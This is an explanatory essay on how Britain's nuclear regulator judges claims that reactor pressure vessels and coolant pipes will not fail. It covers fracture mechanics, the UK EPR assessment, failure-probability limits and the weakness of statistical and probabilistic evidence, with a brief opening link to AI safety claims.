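# Claims that nuclear structures will not fail: how regulators test them, and what this means for AI safety claims

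## Reactor components with nothing behind them if they fail

A reactor pressure vessel is the steel container that holds a nuclear reactor's core and the water that cools it. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, the vessel is an upright cylinder with domed ends, about 13 metres tall and more than 4 metres across, with walls over 20 centimetres thick. Manufacturers weld it together from large forged rings of low-alloy steel and line the inside with a few millimetres of stainless steel to protect against corrosion. Pumps drive water through the vessel at about 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water from boiling as the core heats it from around 290°C to around 325°C.

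Most safety equipment in a nuclear power station has a backup. If a pump stops, another starts, and if a pipe breaks, emergency systems replace the lost water. The pressure vessel has no such backup. British engineers say there is no line of protection if it bursts, meaning that no equipment or barrier would prevent or limit the harm. The operator therefore has to argue that gross failure (sudden, large-scale breakage rather than a leak or small crack) is so unlikely that its consequences can be disregarded. In Britain this is called an incredibility-of-failure claim.

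### What a burst vessel would do

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because fission products in the fuel continue to decay. In a large reactor, with a thermal output of 3,400 megawatts, this decay heat is roughly 200 megawatts in the first seconds and about 20 megawatts a day later. Without water, the fuel overheats, melts and releases radioactive material. Emergency cooling systems prevent this by pumping in water when a pipe breaks, but they rely on an intact vessel to keep the water around the fuel. A vessel with a large split in its wall would not hold the water, however much the pumps supplied.

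The vessel sits inside the containment, a thick concrete building with a leak-tight lining. Designers size the containment for the steam from a complete break of the largest coolant pipe. A burst vessel would release its water through a much larger opening, and water at 300°C turns violently to steam once the pressure drops. Heavy pieces of steel could strike the containment wall, and the recoil could shift the vessel and tear the pipework attached to it. An operator would struggle to prove that the containment would survive, because that would depend on where and how the vessel broke, which is hard to predict. A burst vessel could therefore both end the cooling and breach the building meant to hold in what the overheated fuel released.

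The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain, says in its guide for inspectors, *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), that the catastrophic failure of a large station's vessel "would almost certainly lead to unacceptable radiological consequences". ONR adds that, depending on the course of the accident, the release could be up to about 100 times the size implied by its benchmark for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

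Pressure vessels have burst often enough to make the worry reasonable. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, describes how steam boilers, which typically ran at no more than 10 times atmospheric pressure, were exploding almost daily by the end of the nineteenth century. The boiler of the Mississippi steamer Sultana blew up in 1865, days after a hasty repair with a patch of thinner plate, and probably more than 1,500 people died. In March 1905, an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof, and 58 people died. An inspector had looked at it the previous December. A newspaper report blamed a "hidden defect" and added, "There was no knowledge that it was not in good condition." Thomson draws attention to the double negative. Nobody knew that the boiler was unsafe, but that does not mean anyone knew it was safe.

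Boiler explosions in the United States fell to almost none by about 1970, even though steam pressures had risen many times over. Thomson credits better steel, reliable welding, closer control of operation, methods of finding flaws without cutting the metal, and an understanding of how metal fractures. This record is encouraging for builders of reactor vessels, but it supports their case less than it appears to. For decades boiler-makers learned mainly from a large number of accidents, and the nuclear industry cannot learn about its vessels that way. Reactor vessels are also exposed to neutrons over forty years of service, which boilers never were.

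### Defence in depth and where it runs out

Nuclear designers deal with most possible failures by defence in depth: a series of independent barriers, each able to compensate if the one before it fails. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) has five levels of it, based on the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A coolant pipe shows how they work:

- Level 1 is prevention. The designer makes the pipe from good steel with a generous margin of strength.
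- Level 2 is detection and control. Instruments pick up a small leak, and the operators shut the reactor down.
- Level 3 is protection once a serious fault has happened. The pipe breaks, and emergency pumps keep the core under water.
- Level 4 is the control of a severe accident. The core is damaged all the same, and the containment holds in what escapes from it.
- Level 5 is emergency response. Radioactive material gets out, and the authorities shelter or evacuate the people nearby.

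The safety of a reactor vessel depends almost entirely on preventing it from breaking. An inspection or a leak might reveal a crack in time, but if the vessel breaks, the emergency pumps are of little use without an intact vessel to fill, and the containment may not survive. Evacuation is still possible, but it only reduces the harm from a release that has already happened.

A second vessel built around the first to contain a burst would have to withstand a sudden rush of steam and flying steel, so it would itself be an enormous pressure vessel that might fail. Coolant pipes, control rods and instruments would have to pass through it, and each opening is a possible weak point. It would also obstruct inspection of the inner vessel, which would make failures harder to prevent, and the design depends on preventing them. The vessel can't be duplicated in the way that pumps can, because the core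 can only sit in one vessel. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of the 2014 document, gives the pressure boundary of a reactor as the example of an item for which redundancy "is not practicable". For such items ONR emphasises avoiding defects and tolerating any that remain.

A welded steel reactor vessel has, by design, no spare load-bearing parts. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors instead have thick concrete vessels that many separate steel cables squeeze together, and a few cables can snap without the vessel bursting.

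### How thick steel breaks

Pressure inside a cylinder stretches its wall around the circumference. The stress is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. A pressure of 15.5 megapascals, a radius of 2.2 metres and a wall 0.215 metres thick give a stress of about 160 megapascals. This is around half the stress at which vessel steel begins to deform permanently, so sound steel carries it comfortably.

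Cracked steel may fail under a load that sound steel would carry. The crack cannot carry any load, so stress concentrates at its tip, where it can be many times the average. Whether the crack grows depends on its size, the load, and the steel's toughness, which is its resistance to crack growth. Engineers can use the load and the toughness to calculate the largest crack that the wall will tolerate.

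The toughness of vessel steel depends on its temperature. Warm steel is ductile, meaning that the metal at the tip of a crack stretches and flows, which blunts the tip and absorbs energy. The crack tears slowly, if it advances at all. When the same steel is cold, it cannot flow so easily, and a crack can split the metal along planes of atoms and run at hundreds of metres a second. This is called brittle fracture, and it may come with no warning. In January 1943, the newly built American tanker Schenectady cracked almost in two while moored in calm water. As steel warms through the range of temperatures between brittle and ductile behaviour, its toughness climbs steeply to a plateau called the upper shelf.

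Neutrons from the core raise the temperature range over which the vessel's steel changes from brittle to ductile. They knock atoms out of place, which hinders the deformation that makes the steel tough, so an old vessel may be brittle at a temperature at which it was ductile when new. Copper impurities make the effect worse, and ONR lists copper among the trace elements that can affect the accuracy of test data on embrittlement. The damage is greatest in the part of the wall beside the core, and welds are more likely than plain forged steel to contain flaws, so ONR wants designers to consider keeping welds out of places with high neutron radiation.

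At full power the wall is hot and should be well up on the shelf. Start-up and shutdown leave less margin, because the wall is cooler while the vessel may still be under pressure. Some accidents are worse, such as a broken coolant pipe. The emergency systems then protect the core by injecting cold water, which can put a severe load on the vessel. The water chills the inner surface of the wall, but the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking. The resulting tension pulls on any crack there just as the cold lowers the toughness.

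In its 2014 principles, ONR states that reactor pressure vessels "must" operate on the upper shelf in normal steady running. Where that is impossible, as during start-up, the operator has to show an adequate margin of toughness. The 2026 draft replaces "must" with "should", the usual wording for principles that are guidance and not law. In both versions, ONR also calls for failures to be "gradual and predictable". A crack that tears slowly may produce a leak that instruments can detect, giving operators time to act that they would not have with a brittle crack.

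### Safety cases and the British regulator

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a licence from ONR. The licensee has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. A standard licence condition requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough to run. For instance, a licensee might claim that a vessel will not burst, argue that the manufacturer left no crack large enough to matter, and offer inspection records and steel test results as evidence.

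ONR wants the safety case to be useful to the company as well as to the regulator. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director, described the original purpose of a safety case as "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk", a dutyholder being whoever bears the legal duty. In its 2014 principles, ONR warns against writing a safety case to justify a decision the company has already taken. It also demands that when a company claims something is highly unlikely to fail, the process behind the claim must be correspondingly reliable, because a careless organisation can write a persuasive document about a flawed component. This demand is especially important for claims about vessels.

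Inspectors use two kinds of guidance to judge safety cases. The Safety Assessment Principles are a broad framework that runs from the choice of site to decommissioning. Technical Assessment Guides, such as the 2024 guide on metal structures, explain how to apply the principles to particular subjects. Both are advice to inspectors, and ONR says the principles are neither intended nor sufficient as design standards. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the means to the licensee, which may make a different kind of argument if it can show that the result is as safe. Inspectors therefore decide whether a vessel is acceptable by judging the evidence, much of which they will only have sampled, rather than by using a checklist.

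ONR is revising the principles. It consulted on a new draft between July and September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In its consultation paper, ONR (2026) presents the part on structures as simpler and closer to international practice. The draft merges three principles on highest reliability components, ONR's name for components whose gross failure the safety case discounts, into one. The substance is much the same. Such a component should still be as free of defects as possible and able to tolerate those it has, and operators should still avoid relying on claims of extremely high integrity wherever they can. Regulators are also under pressure to work faster. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR and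 the Environment Agency have told ministers how they plan to speed up the licensing of new designs and construction projects.

All the guidance rests on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The licensee starts from established good practice. Where good practice does not settle the matter, the licensee must keep adding safety measures until it can show that the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is worth is therefore still required. For a vessel, such measures might be a cleaner steel, a design with fewer welds or an additional inspection.

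ONR's 2024 guide requires a minimum level of evidence for any claim that a vessel will not fail. A licensee that falls short of this minimum cannot use ALARP to argue that more evidence would cost too much. The cost of an inspection has no bearing on whether the steel contains a crack. ALARP applies only above the minimum, as a reason to improve the case further.

It is harder to settle how much evidence is enough. Too few reactor vessels have run for too few years for statistics to establish a very low rate of failure, and ONR does not think that theoretical models can do so with confidence either. ONR relies instead on sound engineering practice to give a high level of confidence in the vessel throughout its life. British specialists have argued over what that requires since the early 1970s, when the metallurgist Sir Alan Cottrell voiced concerns about the pressurised water reactors then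 proposed for Britain. Developers of artificial intelligence now sometimes argue that a system cannot cause a particular harm. In both fields, the regulator has to decide what to accept as evidence that something will not happen when there is no other protection if the claim is wrong.

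## What it means to claim that failure is incredible

An operator that claims incredibility of failure is saying that gross failure of a component is too unlikely to consider at any time in its life, in accidents as well as in normal running. ONR also expects the operator to show that the failure of something else would not make the component fail, for example if a broken pipe or flying debris hit it.

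The claim rules out only certain kinds of failure. The French companies EDF and AREVA made it for seven types of component when they sought British approval for the UK EPR, a large pressurised water reactor. ONR's *Step 4 Structural Integrity Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011) lists each component with the failure the companies ruled out. They claimed that the reactor vessel would not break or throw off fragments, that the flywheels, which keep the coolant pumps turning after a loss of power, would not throw off fragments, and that the main coolant pipes would not break in two. Cracks and small leaks remain possible, and the operator still has to plan for them.

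### The premises

ONR allows the claim only if the consequences of gross failure would be unacceptable, or if the operator cannot show that they would be acceptable. For example, a reactor operator might suspect that the containment would survive most of the ways in which a vessel could burst, but unless the operator can demonstrate this, the safety case must assume that the containment would not survive.

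Usually the consequences are unacceptable because there is no line of protection against the failure. If emergency pumps or a second barrier could deal with it, the operator could show by analysis that the consequences were tolerable, as operators do for most faults.

The remaining premise, that failure is unlikely enough to discount, is the one that needs all the evidence. Severe consequences and missing protection explain why the operator needs the claim, but they do not show that it is true. People can easily mistake "this must not fail" for "this will not fail". Severe consequences make the claim harder to establish, because the larger the possible release, the less likely it must be before anyone can reasonably ignore it.

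### Incredible, impossible and unanalysed

An "incredible" failure is still possible. No law of physics prevents a steel vessel from bursting, and ONR accepts that a safety case of this kind cannot be a formal proof. It would not believe an operator who claimed a failure rate much lower than one in 10 million to one in 100 million per vessel per year.

"Incredible" also means something different from "beyond the design basis". The design basis is the set of faults that designers must show, using pessimistic assumptions, the plant can withstand. Many faults lie outside it because they are rare, but designers may still analyse them and provide some protection. An incredible failure also lies outside the design basis, but the safety case depends on it not happening.

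EDF and AREVA's *Integrity of the Reactor Coolant Pressure Boundary* (2012) leaves failure of the vessel out of the design of the protection systems but still includes it in the estimate of the plant's overall risk. The estimate assumes that the containment could withstand the resulting accident, and the companies call the risk negligible. If they could prove this assumption about the containment to the standard that regulators demand for design basis faults, they would have little need to claim that the vessel cannot burst.

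On the UK EPR, ONR had most trouble with the confusion between failures that are incredible and failures that nobody had analysed. An early report by EDF and AREVA used the phrase "components whose gross failure must be discounted" for two groups of components. If a component in the first group broke, the consequences would probably be unacceptable. The companies said the consequences would be acceptable for the second group, but they had not worked them out in detail because failure seemed so unlikely. ONR found the wording potentially confusing, and the companies revised it.

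The companies also wrote that the steel structure holding up the core inside the vessel had such high integrity that gross failure could be discounted. This sounds like an incredibility-of-failure claim, but their argument was that the structure was unlikely to fail and that the plant could cope if it did. Eight supports around the core would stop it from falling more than 20 millimetres, and three of the eight would be strong enough to bear the load. ONR accepted that the structure did not belong on the list of highest reliability components, although it wanted better evidence about one way the fuel might be damaged.

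ONR was stricter about ordinary vessels, tanks, pumps and valves. It rejected EDF and AREVA's proposal to discount breaks in these components if the manufacturer had followed RCC-M, the French design code for nuclear equipment. ONR thought the code generally acceptable for nuclear pressure equipment, but did not accept that following it made a break too unlikely to consider. The companies had to either show that the consequences of a break were tolerable or meet the full requirements for a highest reliability component.

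### ONR's conditions for considering the claim

ONR says in its 2024 guide on metal structures that it "does not seek or encourage" safety cases of this type, though it will assess them on their merits. It warns against declaring a component highly reliable as a "time-saver", to avoid analysing what would happen if it broke. That analysis has to come first, because without it an operator does not know whether it is entitled to make the claim.

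ONR also rejects any case that consists only of asserting that the component is robust. A thick wall can still have a dangerous crack, so the operator has to account for the worst crack the wall might contain, when the metal is most brittle and under the heaviest load it could face.

For these components, ONR expects much more than compliance with the design code, including third-party surveillance, repeated inspections, checks on the steel's composition, mechanical tests and calculations of how the component would behave if it contained a crack. In an early review of another design, the UK ABWR boiling water reactor, ONR listed two strengths that reflect these rules. The designer had a systematic way of identifying which components needed the claim, and it proposed to justify them by more than compliance with the code.

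The test is demanding, but a real vessel can pass it without every detail being flawless. Inspectors look for a very high standard throughout, and for enough overlap between the precautions that no single shortcoming could cause gross failure by itself.

### What ALARP can and cannot do

In its 2011 assessment, ONR asked whether the proposals for each component claimed to have the highest reliability met a minimum level for that claim, and whether the companies had done all that was reasonably practicable. ALARP applies only to the second question. In its guide, ONR treats the minimum conditions for a plausible claim as equivalent to the upper limit on tolerable risk.

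The arithmetic of ALARP gives another reason for keeping the two apart. EDF and AREVA's *Review of possible design modifications to confirm design meets ALARP principle* (2012) sets out the usual calculation of what a safety improvement is worth:

value = A × C × ΔF × T

A is the cost of the accident to society, C is a factor that discounts future losses, ΔF is the reduction in the yearly frequency of the accident, and T is the number of years the plant will run (60 for the UK EPR). If the improvement would cost grossly more than this value, it may not be reasonably practicable.

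Suppose that a burst vessel would cost £100 billion. EDF and AREVA gave vessel failure a frequency of one in 100 million per year. At that frequency, removing the risk completely for 60 years would be worth £60,000 before discounting, which would pay for very little inspection. If the real frequency were one in 100,000 per year, it would be worth £60 million. The result depends on the frequency, and the low figure is justified only if the evidence for the vessel's integrity is good. An operator that used this calculation to excuse a gap in the evidence would be assuming what the evidence was supposed to show.

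The same reasoning is useful above the minimum. The UK EPR's vessel has a weld around its middle, level with the part of the core where the neutron radiation is most intense. The designers of Sizewell B, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, had avoided putting a weld there. EDF and AREVA considered moving the weld but decided against it. A thick steel reflector around the core would protect the weld, so that in 60 years it would receive about a third of the neutron dose that the previous French design receives in 40. Moving it would also have meant giving up a large one-piece forging that avoided a different weld in the thickest part of the vessel. ONR had found the mid-height weld satisfactory at an earlier stage of its review, so the companies were choosing between two sound designs and could reasonably compare the advantages and disadvantages of each.

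The rule is harder to apply to old plant. Nobody can reforge a vessel that has been running for 30 years, so the temptation to argue from cost is likely to be strongest where the evidence is oldest. ONR acknowledges that, for existing structures in general, inspectors may sometimes have to rely on ALARP arguments when a structure has degraded or contains defects, but highest reliability components still have to meet the minimum.

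### Break preclusion and American practice

France and Germany developed a related idea called break preclusion and wrote it into joint technical guidelines for new pressurised water reactors. EDF and AREVA apply it to the UK EPR's main coolant pipes, which carry water between the vessel, the steam generators and the pumps. They had not used it on earlier French reactors.

EDF and AREVA describe four lines of defence. Good design and manufacture prevent damage, and monitoring and inspection detect any that develops in service. These two allow the designer to exclude a complete break of the pipe from the design basis. The other two apply if those precautions fail. Leak detection should reveal a crack through the wall before the pipe breaks, and the emergency cooling and containment should cope even with a complete break.

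The companies compared this with the British approach and found that their first three lines covered everything in it. Britain does not require the fourth, because British specialists assume that gross failure of such a component would automatically lead to an unacceptable release. Break preclusion therefore lets a designer discount a failure and still provide some protection against it, whereas the British claim applies to failures that have no protection. The closer French equivalent is the category that EDF and AREVA call "non-breakable", which covers components, including the vessel, whose failure could leave the plant unable to return to a safe state.

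Break preclusion removes the need for anti-whip restraints, which are heavy steel structures that hold a broken pipe in place while water rushes out of it. It also reduces the largest break that the safety systems must handle under pessimistic assumptions. MDEP's *EPR Assessment of 2A Large Break Loss of Coolant Accident (2A-LOCA) Analysis* (2020), a joint report by national regulators that had reviewed or were following the EPR, gives the opening of the main coolant pipe as 4,776 square centimetres and that of the largest pipe connected to it as 840.

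Regulators did not all accept the reduction. Finland's rules require emergency cooling that can cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe, so the Finnish EPR, Olkiluoto 3, has larger tanks of emergency cooling water than the standard design. It also has the restraints. For Flamanville 3, France allowed a special study of the break using realistic assumptions, such as no safety equipment being out of service for maintenance. China's regulator asked the owner of the Taishan plant for additional calculations on stricter assumptions. The first set put the temperature of the fuel cladding above the limit of 1,200°C. The owner then used a statistical method that allowed for uncertainty, and the result fell within the limit. Break preclusion does keep some protection in reserve, but how much depends on the assumptions.

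American regulators licensed the country's existing reactors under rules that treat the vessel much as British regulators do, but with less argument about each one. The emergency cooling has to handle breaks up to a complete break of the largest coolant pipe, but plants are not designed to protect against failure of the vessel itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies instead on preventing that failure. It requires an extremely low probability of gross rupture, and it limits how brittle a vessel may become and the pressures and temperatures at which it may operate. An American owner mostly shows that it complies with these rules and with the design code, while a British owner has to go beyond the code and make the case for the particular vessel.

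Since the 1980s, the Commission has allowed owners to leave out steel pipe restraints where they can show that a break is extremely unlikely, but it has not let them use the same argument to shrink the emergency cooling or the containment. This is more cautious than break preclusion.

### Three components

The reactor vessel clearly fits the definition, because no practicable equipment would deal with a burst. By contrast, a leak from a tank in a chemical plant on a nuclear site may have only slight radiological consequences if a second container catches the liquid and the operators can detect the leak and recover it. ONR says that ordinary industrial standards may be sufficient for such equipment. The tank might be more likely to fail than a reactor vessel, but the safety case does not depend on the tank staying intact.

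Justifying the claim that a failure is tolerable can take a lot of work. One example is the UK EPR's accumulators, the tanks that force water into the reactor after a pipe breaks. Each holds 32 cubic metres of water under nitrogen at 47 times atmospheric pressure and weighs 38.6 tonnes when empty. EDF and AREVA did not put them on the list of highest reliability components, so they had to consider what a burst tank would do. In one of their scenarios, a seam splits and the whole tank flies sideways with an energy of 6.25 megajoules, or about 65 kilometres an hour. They calculated that a concrete wall half a metre thick would stop it, and the containment wall is 1.3 metres thick.

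ONR thought the scenarios were reasonable but the analysis was incomplete. The companies had said little about the hot water and gas that would escape, or about pieces of concrete that the impact might knock loose. They had also relied on expert judgement to conclude that the reactor could survive the loss of several systems at once. ONR asked for more work on the consequences and didn't suggest that the companies could avoid it by claiming that the tanks would not fail. That claim would have required stronger evidence.

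The main coolant pipe fits the definition awkwardly. EDF and AREVA claimed that a complete break was too unlikely to consider, but they also said that the consequences of a break should be acceptable because the emergency cooling and the containment could withstand it. On a strict reading of the definition, a component whose failure is acceptable does not need the claim that failure is too unlikely to consider. The companies answered that their list also included components whose failure they had not fully shown to be acceptable. Their studies of a broken pipe used realistic assumptions rather than the pessimistic ones that a full design basis analysis would have used.

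ONR let the companies put the pipe on the list but judged it as though the protection did not exist. Its inspector noted the studies of a broken pipe but gave them no credit when deciding whether the pipe would break. On that basis, ONR found that the case was not yet good enough. The pipework had eleven types of weld, and the companies' own review had shown that only two were fully accessible for ultrasonic inspection from both sides. ONR also asked whether the designers should fit anti-whip restraints as a reasonably practicable extra.

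EDF and AREVA considered four responses. They concluded that they could not leave the pipe as it was and keep the claim. The other options were to reshape the pipe to give inspectors better access, to add an ultrasonic technique that was better at finding upright cracks, or to abandon the claim, analyse the break fully and fit restraints. They chose to reshape the pipe and add the technique. They rejected the restraints because they thought the safety drawbacks outweighed the advantages. They had argued earlier that restraints would obstruct the inspection of the welds.

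ONR's refusal to give credit for the protection later looked wise. During the design review, it had concluded that the risk from a broken coolant pipe was as low as reasonably practicable, partly because calculations showed that the fuel would stay cool enough. By 2020, plans for running the British reactors had raised the predicted power peaks in the core, and MDEP reported that the earlier calculations might no longer give the same result. Confidence then rested on the integrity of the pipe. Newer preliminary calculations showed no significant difference for the fuel, so the protection may well be intact. But if ONR had accepted a weaker pipe in 2011 because the emergency cooling could handle a break, it would have had to reconsider that decision.

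### Does the claim let designers avoid building protection?

The coolant pipe gives some support to the complaint that this category lets designers avoid building protection. Finland insisted on a full design basis analysis and got restraints and larger water tanks, whereas Britain accepted the claim and got neither. A designer who can declare a failure incredible has one less accident to design for and can leave out expensive equipment.

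ONR replies that the claim is a last resort and is hard to support. An operator has to show that it has no better way to deal with the consequences of failure, and then produce more evidence than the design code requires, for the whole life of the component. ONR also expects designers to check that a failure they have excluded would not cause a sudden jump in the harm, so EDF and AREVA still had to study the broken pipe. Adding protection is not always an improvement, because a restraint that limits the damage from a broken pipe may also hide the weld where the break would start.

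This is a good answer for the vessel, where there is no protection to leave out. It also worked for the accumulators and the ordinary tanks, where ONR made the companies do the analysis they had hoped to avoid. It is less convincing for the pipe, because the Finnish plant shows that a designer can fit restraints. The British decision to do without them depends on a judgement that access for inspection matters more. That may be right, but without restraints, safety depends even more on the inspections and the other evidence that the pipe will not break.

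## How small a probability can be claimed, and how it could be known

If safety depends on a vessel not bursting, there must be a limit on how likely a burst can be. *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) presents the findings of the Technical Advisory Group on Structural Integrity (TAGSI), a British expert panel on nuclear plant. The panel calls a failure incredible if its frequency is below 10⁻⁷ per year, or one in 10 million. The demonstrated failure rate for conventional pressure vessels is about 10⁻⁵ per year, or one in 100,000, so to meet this standard a reactor vessel has to be at least a hundred times less likely to fail than an ordinary one.

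If 400 reactor vessels worldwide each run for 60 years, they accumulate 24,000 vessel years. The chance of at least one burst in that time would be about 21% at the ordinary rate and about 0.2% at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per vessel year.

An operator has to claim a failure probability no higher than TAGSI's figure of about 10⁻⁷. The lowest it can plausibly claim is ONR's limit of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per vessel year, which ONR describes as a rule of thumb that people in Britain have generally accepted for many years. The operator therefore has only a narrow range of figures to choose from.

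For a single pipe weld, ONR's corresponding limit is 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. This is lower than the limit for a vessel, but a plant has many welds and their risks add up. If an operator discounted the failure of 100 welds at 10⁻⁸ each, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per year, ten times TAGSI's figure for incredibility. ONR concludes that a safety case should not rely on discounting gross failure for large numbers of welds.

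### Working back from the number of deaths

ONR can also start from an accident's consequences. Its Target 9 covers accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 people or more, either immediately or through later cancers. The target's upper level is that the combined frequency of all such accidents should not exceed 10⁻⁵ per year. Its objective is 10⁻⁷ per year, below which ONR considers the risk broadly acceptable. ONR's policy is that a new plant should at least meet the upper level.

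The upper level agrees with the 1990 Barnes report on a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, which held that an accident causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. ONR's predecessors first tried to set the target as a quantity of two particular radioactive substances released. That was hard to relate to deaths and to apply to sites where other substances were the main concern, so in 2006 they changed the target to a number of deaths. The calculation covers 100 years and only the UK population.

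Since a burst vessel might release up to 100 times more than the accident that Target 9 describes, ONR reasons that it should be 100 times rarer, which keeps the expected harm the same. One hundred deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and 10,000 deaths at 10⁻⁷ per year both average one death per thousand years. A regulator who thought a single accident with 10,000 deaths was worse than a hundred accidents with 100 deaths each would ask for an even lower frequency.

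Target 9 covers every large accident at the site, and ONR does not want one class of accident to account for too much of the total. For a related target it suggests a share of about one tenth, and it tells inspectors to consider the same idea here. The calculation then runs as follows:

| | Upper level, per year | Objective, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Target 9, all accidents with 100 or more deaths | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
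| Consequences 100 times greater | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| One tenth of the total for vessel failure | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The upper level works out to 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, the same range in which ONR stops believing claims about vessels. The objective is well below that range. On this reasoning, an owner with the best case that ONR would find plausible could barely meet the upper level for the worst release, and no owner could credibly claim to meet the objective.

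ONR says that inspectors may find this perspective useful, but it does not use the calculation as a pass mark. It describes Target 9 as a guide to whether a risk needs more detailed analysis. The factor of 100 is the top of a range that depends on how much radioactive material the reactor holds and how the accident unfolds. The calculation shows why the evidence for a vessel has to be so strong, but not whether any particular vessel is strong enough.

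### Why experience cannot prove the figure

No steel pressure vessel in a commercial water-cooled reactor is known to have burst because of a crack. With no failures to count, this record can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose each vessel has a probability p of bursting in a year. The chance that n vessel years pass without a burst is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value above which a record with no bursts would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

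ONR estimates that water-cooled reactors worldwide had accumulated about 15,000 reactor years by the end of 2015. The limit is therefore 3/15,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world* lists 413 reactors in operation at the end of 2025, most of them water-cooled. Ten more years at roughly 400 reactors would bring the total to about 19,000 reactor years and the limit to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. To show a rate of 10⁻⁷ this way, the industry would need 30 million reactor years without a burst, which would take about 75,000 years at the present rate.

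The existing record is also weak evidence that reactor vessels burst less often than ordinary ones. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, the chance of no bursts in 19,000 years would be 99.8%. If reactor vessels were no better than ordinary ones, at 10⁻⁵, it would still be 83%.

Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because they are calculated as if every reactor year were a trial of the same object. Some water-cooled reactors, such as Canada's CANDU design, hold their fuel in hundreds of separate pressure tubes and have no large steel vessel. Where there are vessels, they differ in steel, manufacturer and age, and a vessel's performance in its first ten years is little guide to how it will behave after fifty years of neutron damage. ONR tells inspectors to ask how large an operating database is, how its compilers collected the events and how relevant those events are to the safety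 case. It also warns that the international incident reporting system does not include every event. It concludes that operating experience alone is unlikely to be an adequate basis for a safety case.

Conventional vessels are a more useful starting point because there are so many of them. Around 300,000 vessel years without a failure would support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per vessel year. But the remaining factor of 100 has to come from reasons to think a reactor vessel is better than an ordinary one, such as cleaner steel and more thorough inspection. Those advantages also have to outweigh the reactor vessel's disadvantages, above all its exposure to neutrons.

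### What probabilistic calculation adds

Engineers could try to calculate the rate instead. The usual calculation for a vessel is deterministic and does not produce a probability. The engineer assumes pessimistic values for crack size, load and toughness, then checks whether the wall would still hold and by what margin.

In probabilistic fracture mechanics, the engineer replaces each of these fixed values with a range of possible values, each with its own probability. A computer picks a crack, a load and a toughness at random, works out whether the crack would spread, and repeats this millions of times. The fraction of trials in which the vessel breaks is the estimated probability of failure.

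In *Probabilistic Structural Integrity*, Zentuti, Booker and colleagues (2018) make the general case for probabilistic methods. Engineers have used explicit safety factors since about the 1850s to cover what they do not know, which is why some people call them "factors of ignorance". A large factor may waste material, or it may still fail to cover the real uncertainty. In one example, a forged steel foot pedal needed to be 33 millimetres deep with a conventional safety factor of three, but 22 millimetres deep according to the probabilistic calculation.

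By varying one input at a time, engineers can find out which ones most affect a reactor vessel's calculated probability of failure. Zentuti and colleagues note that generally only a few matter most. This is the benefit of the calculation for a vessel, since nobody wants to make one a third thinner. If the result depended mostly on the number of large cracks near one weld, the owner would know where to inspect more carefully, even if nobody trusted the final probability.

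There are good reasons not to trust a failure probability estimated by simulation. A computer can easily run 30 million trials of a model, but engineers can't learn from them anything about the steel that they left out of the model. The failures also tend to occur when an unusually large crack is in unusually brittle metal, and engineers have the fewest measurements of these extremes.

Suppose that a vessel breaks only if some property of the steel is 5.2 standard deviations worse than average. If the property follows a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 10⁻⁷. The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped, but has slightly heavier tails. Two standard deviations from the average, the curves almost agree, with 2.3% of values lying beyond that point on the normal curve and 2.6% on the logistic, and an engineer could not tell them apart from a few dozen test pieces. At 5.2 standard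 deviations, the logistic curve gives about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 800 times higher. Whether the failure was judged incredible or more likely than the failure of an ordinary vessel would then depend on a choice of curve that the data could not settle.

ONR therefore treats probabilistic analysis as secondary to engineering practice. It says that, even where there is enough data to give some confidence, a probabilistic safety case is "unlikely to be acceptable without substantial evidence-based support". ONR finds claimed frequencies harder to trust as they fall below 10⁻⁵, partly because nobody has been able to check the models against real failures.

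ONR does see some uses for the estimates. They can help decide whether a fault belongs in the design basis, for which the threshold is 10⁻⁵ per year for faults that begin inside the plant. An operator can also put a representative failure rate into the analysis of the whole plant to see how much it affects the result. If the result is sensitive to that rate, ONR wants substantial engineering support for the rate, including at least a judgement that the component resembles those in the database it came from.

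### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very small probabilities this assumption may matter more than anything in the calculation. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance has really given its chance on the condition that the argument is correct. The overall probability also has to include the case where it is not:

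P(burst) = P(burst | sound) × P(sound) + P(burst | flawed) × P(flawed)

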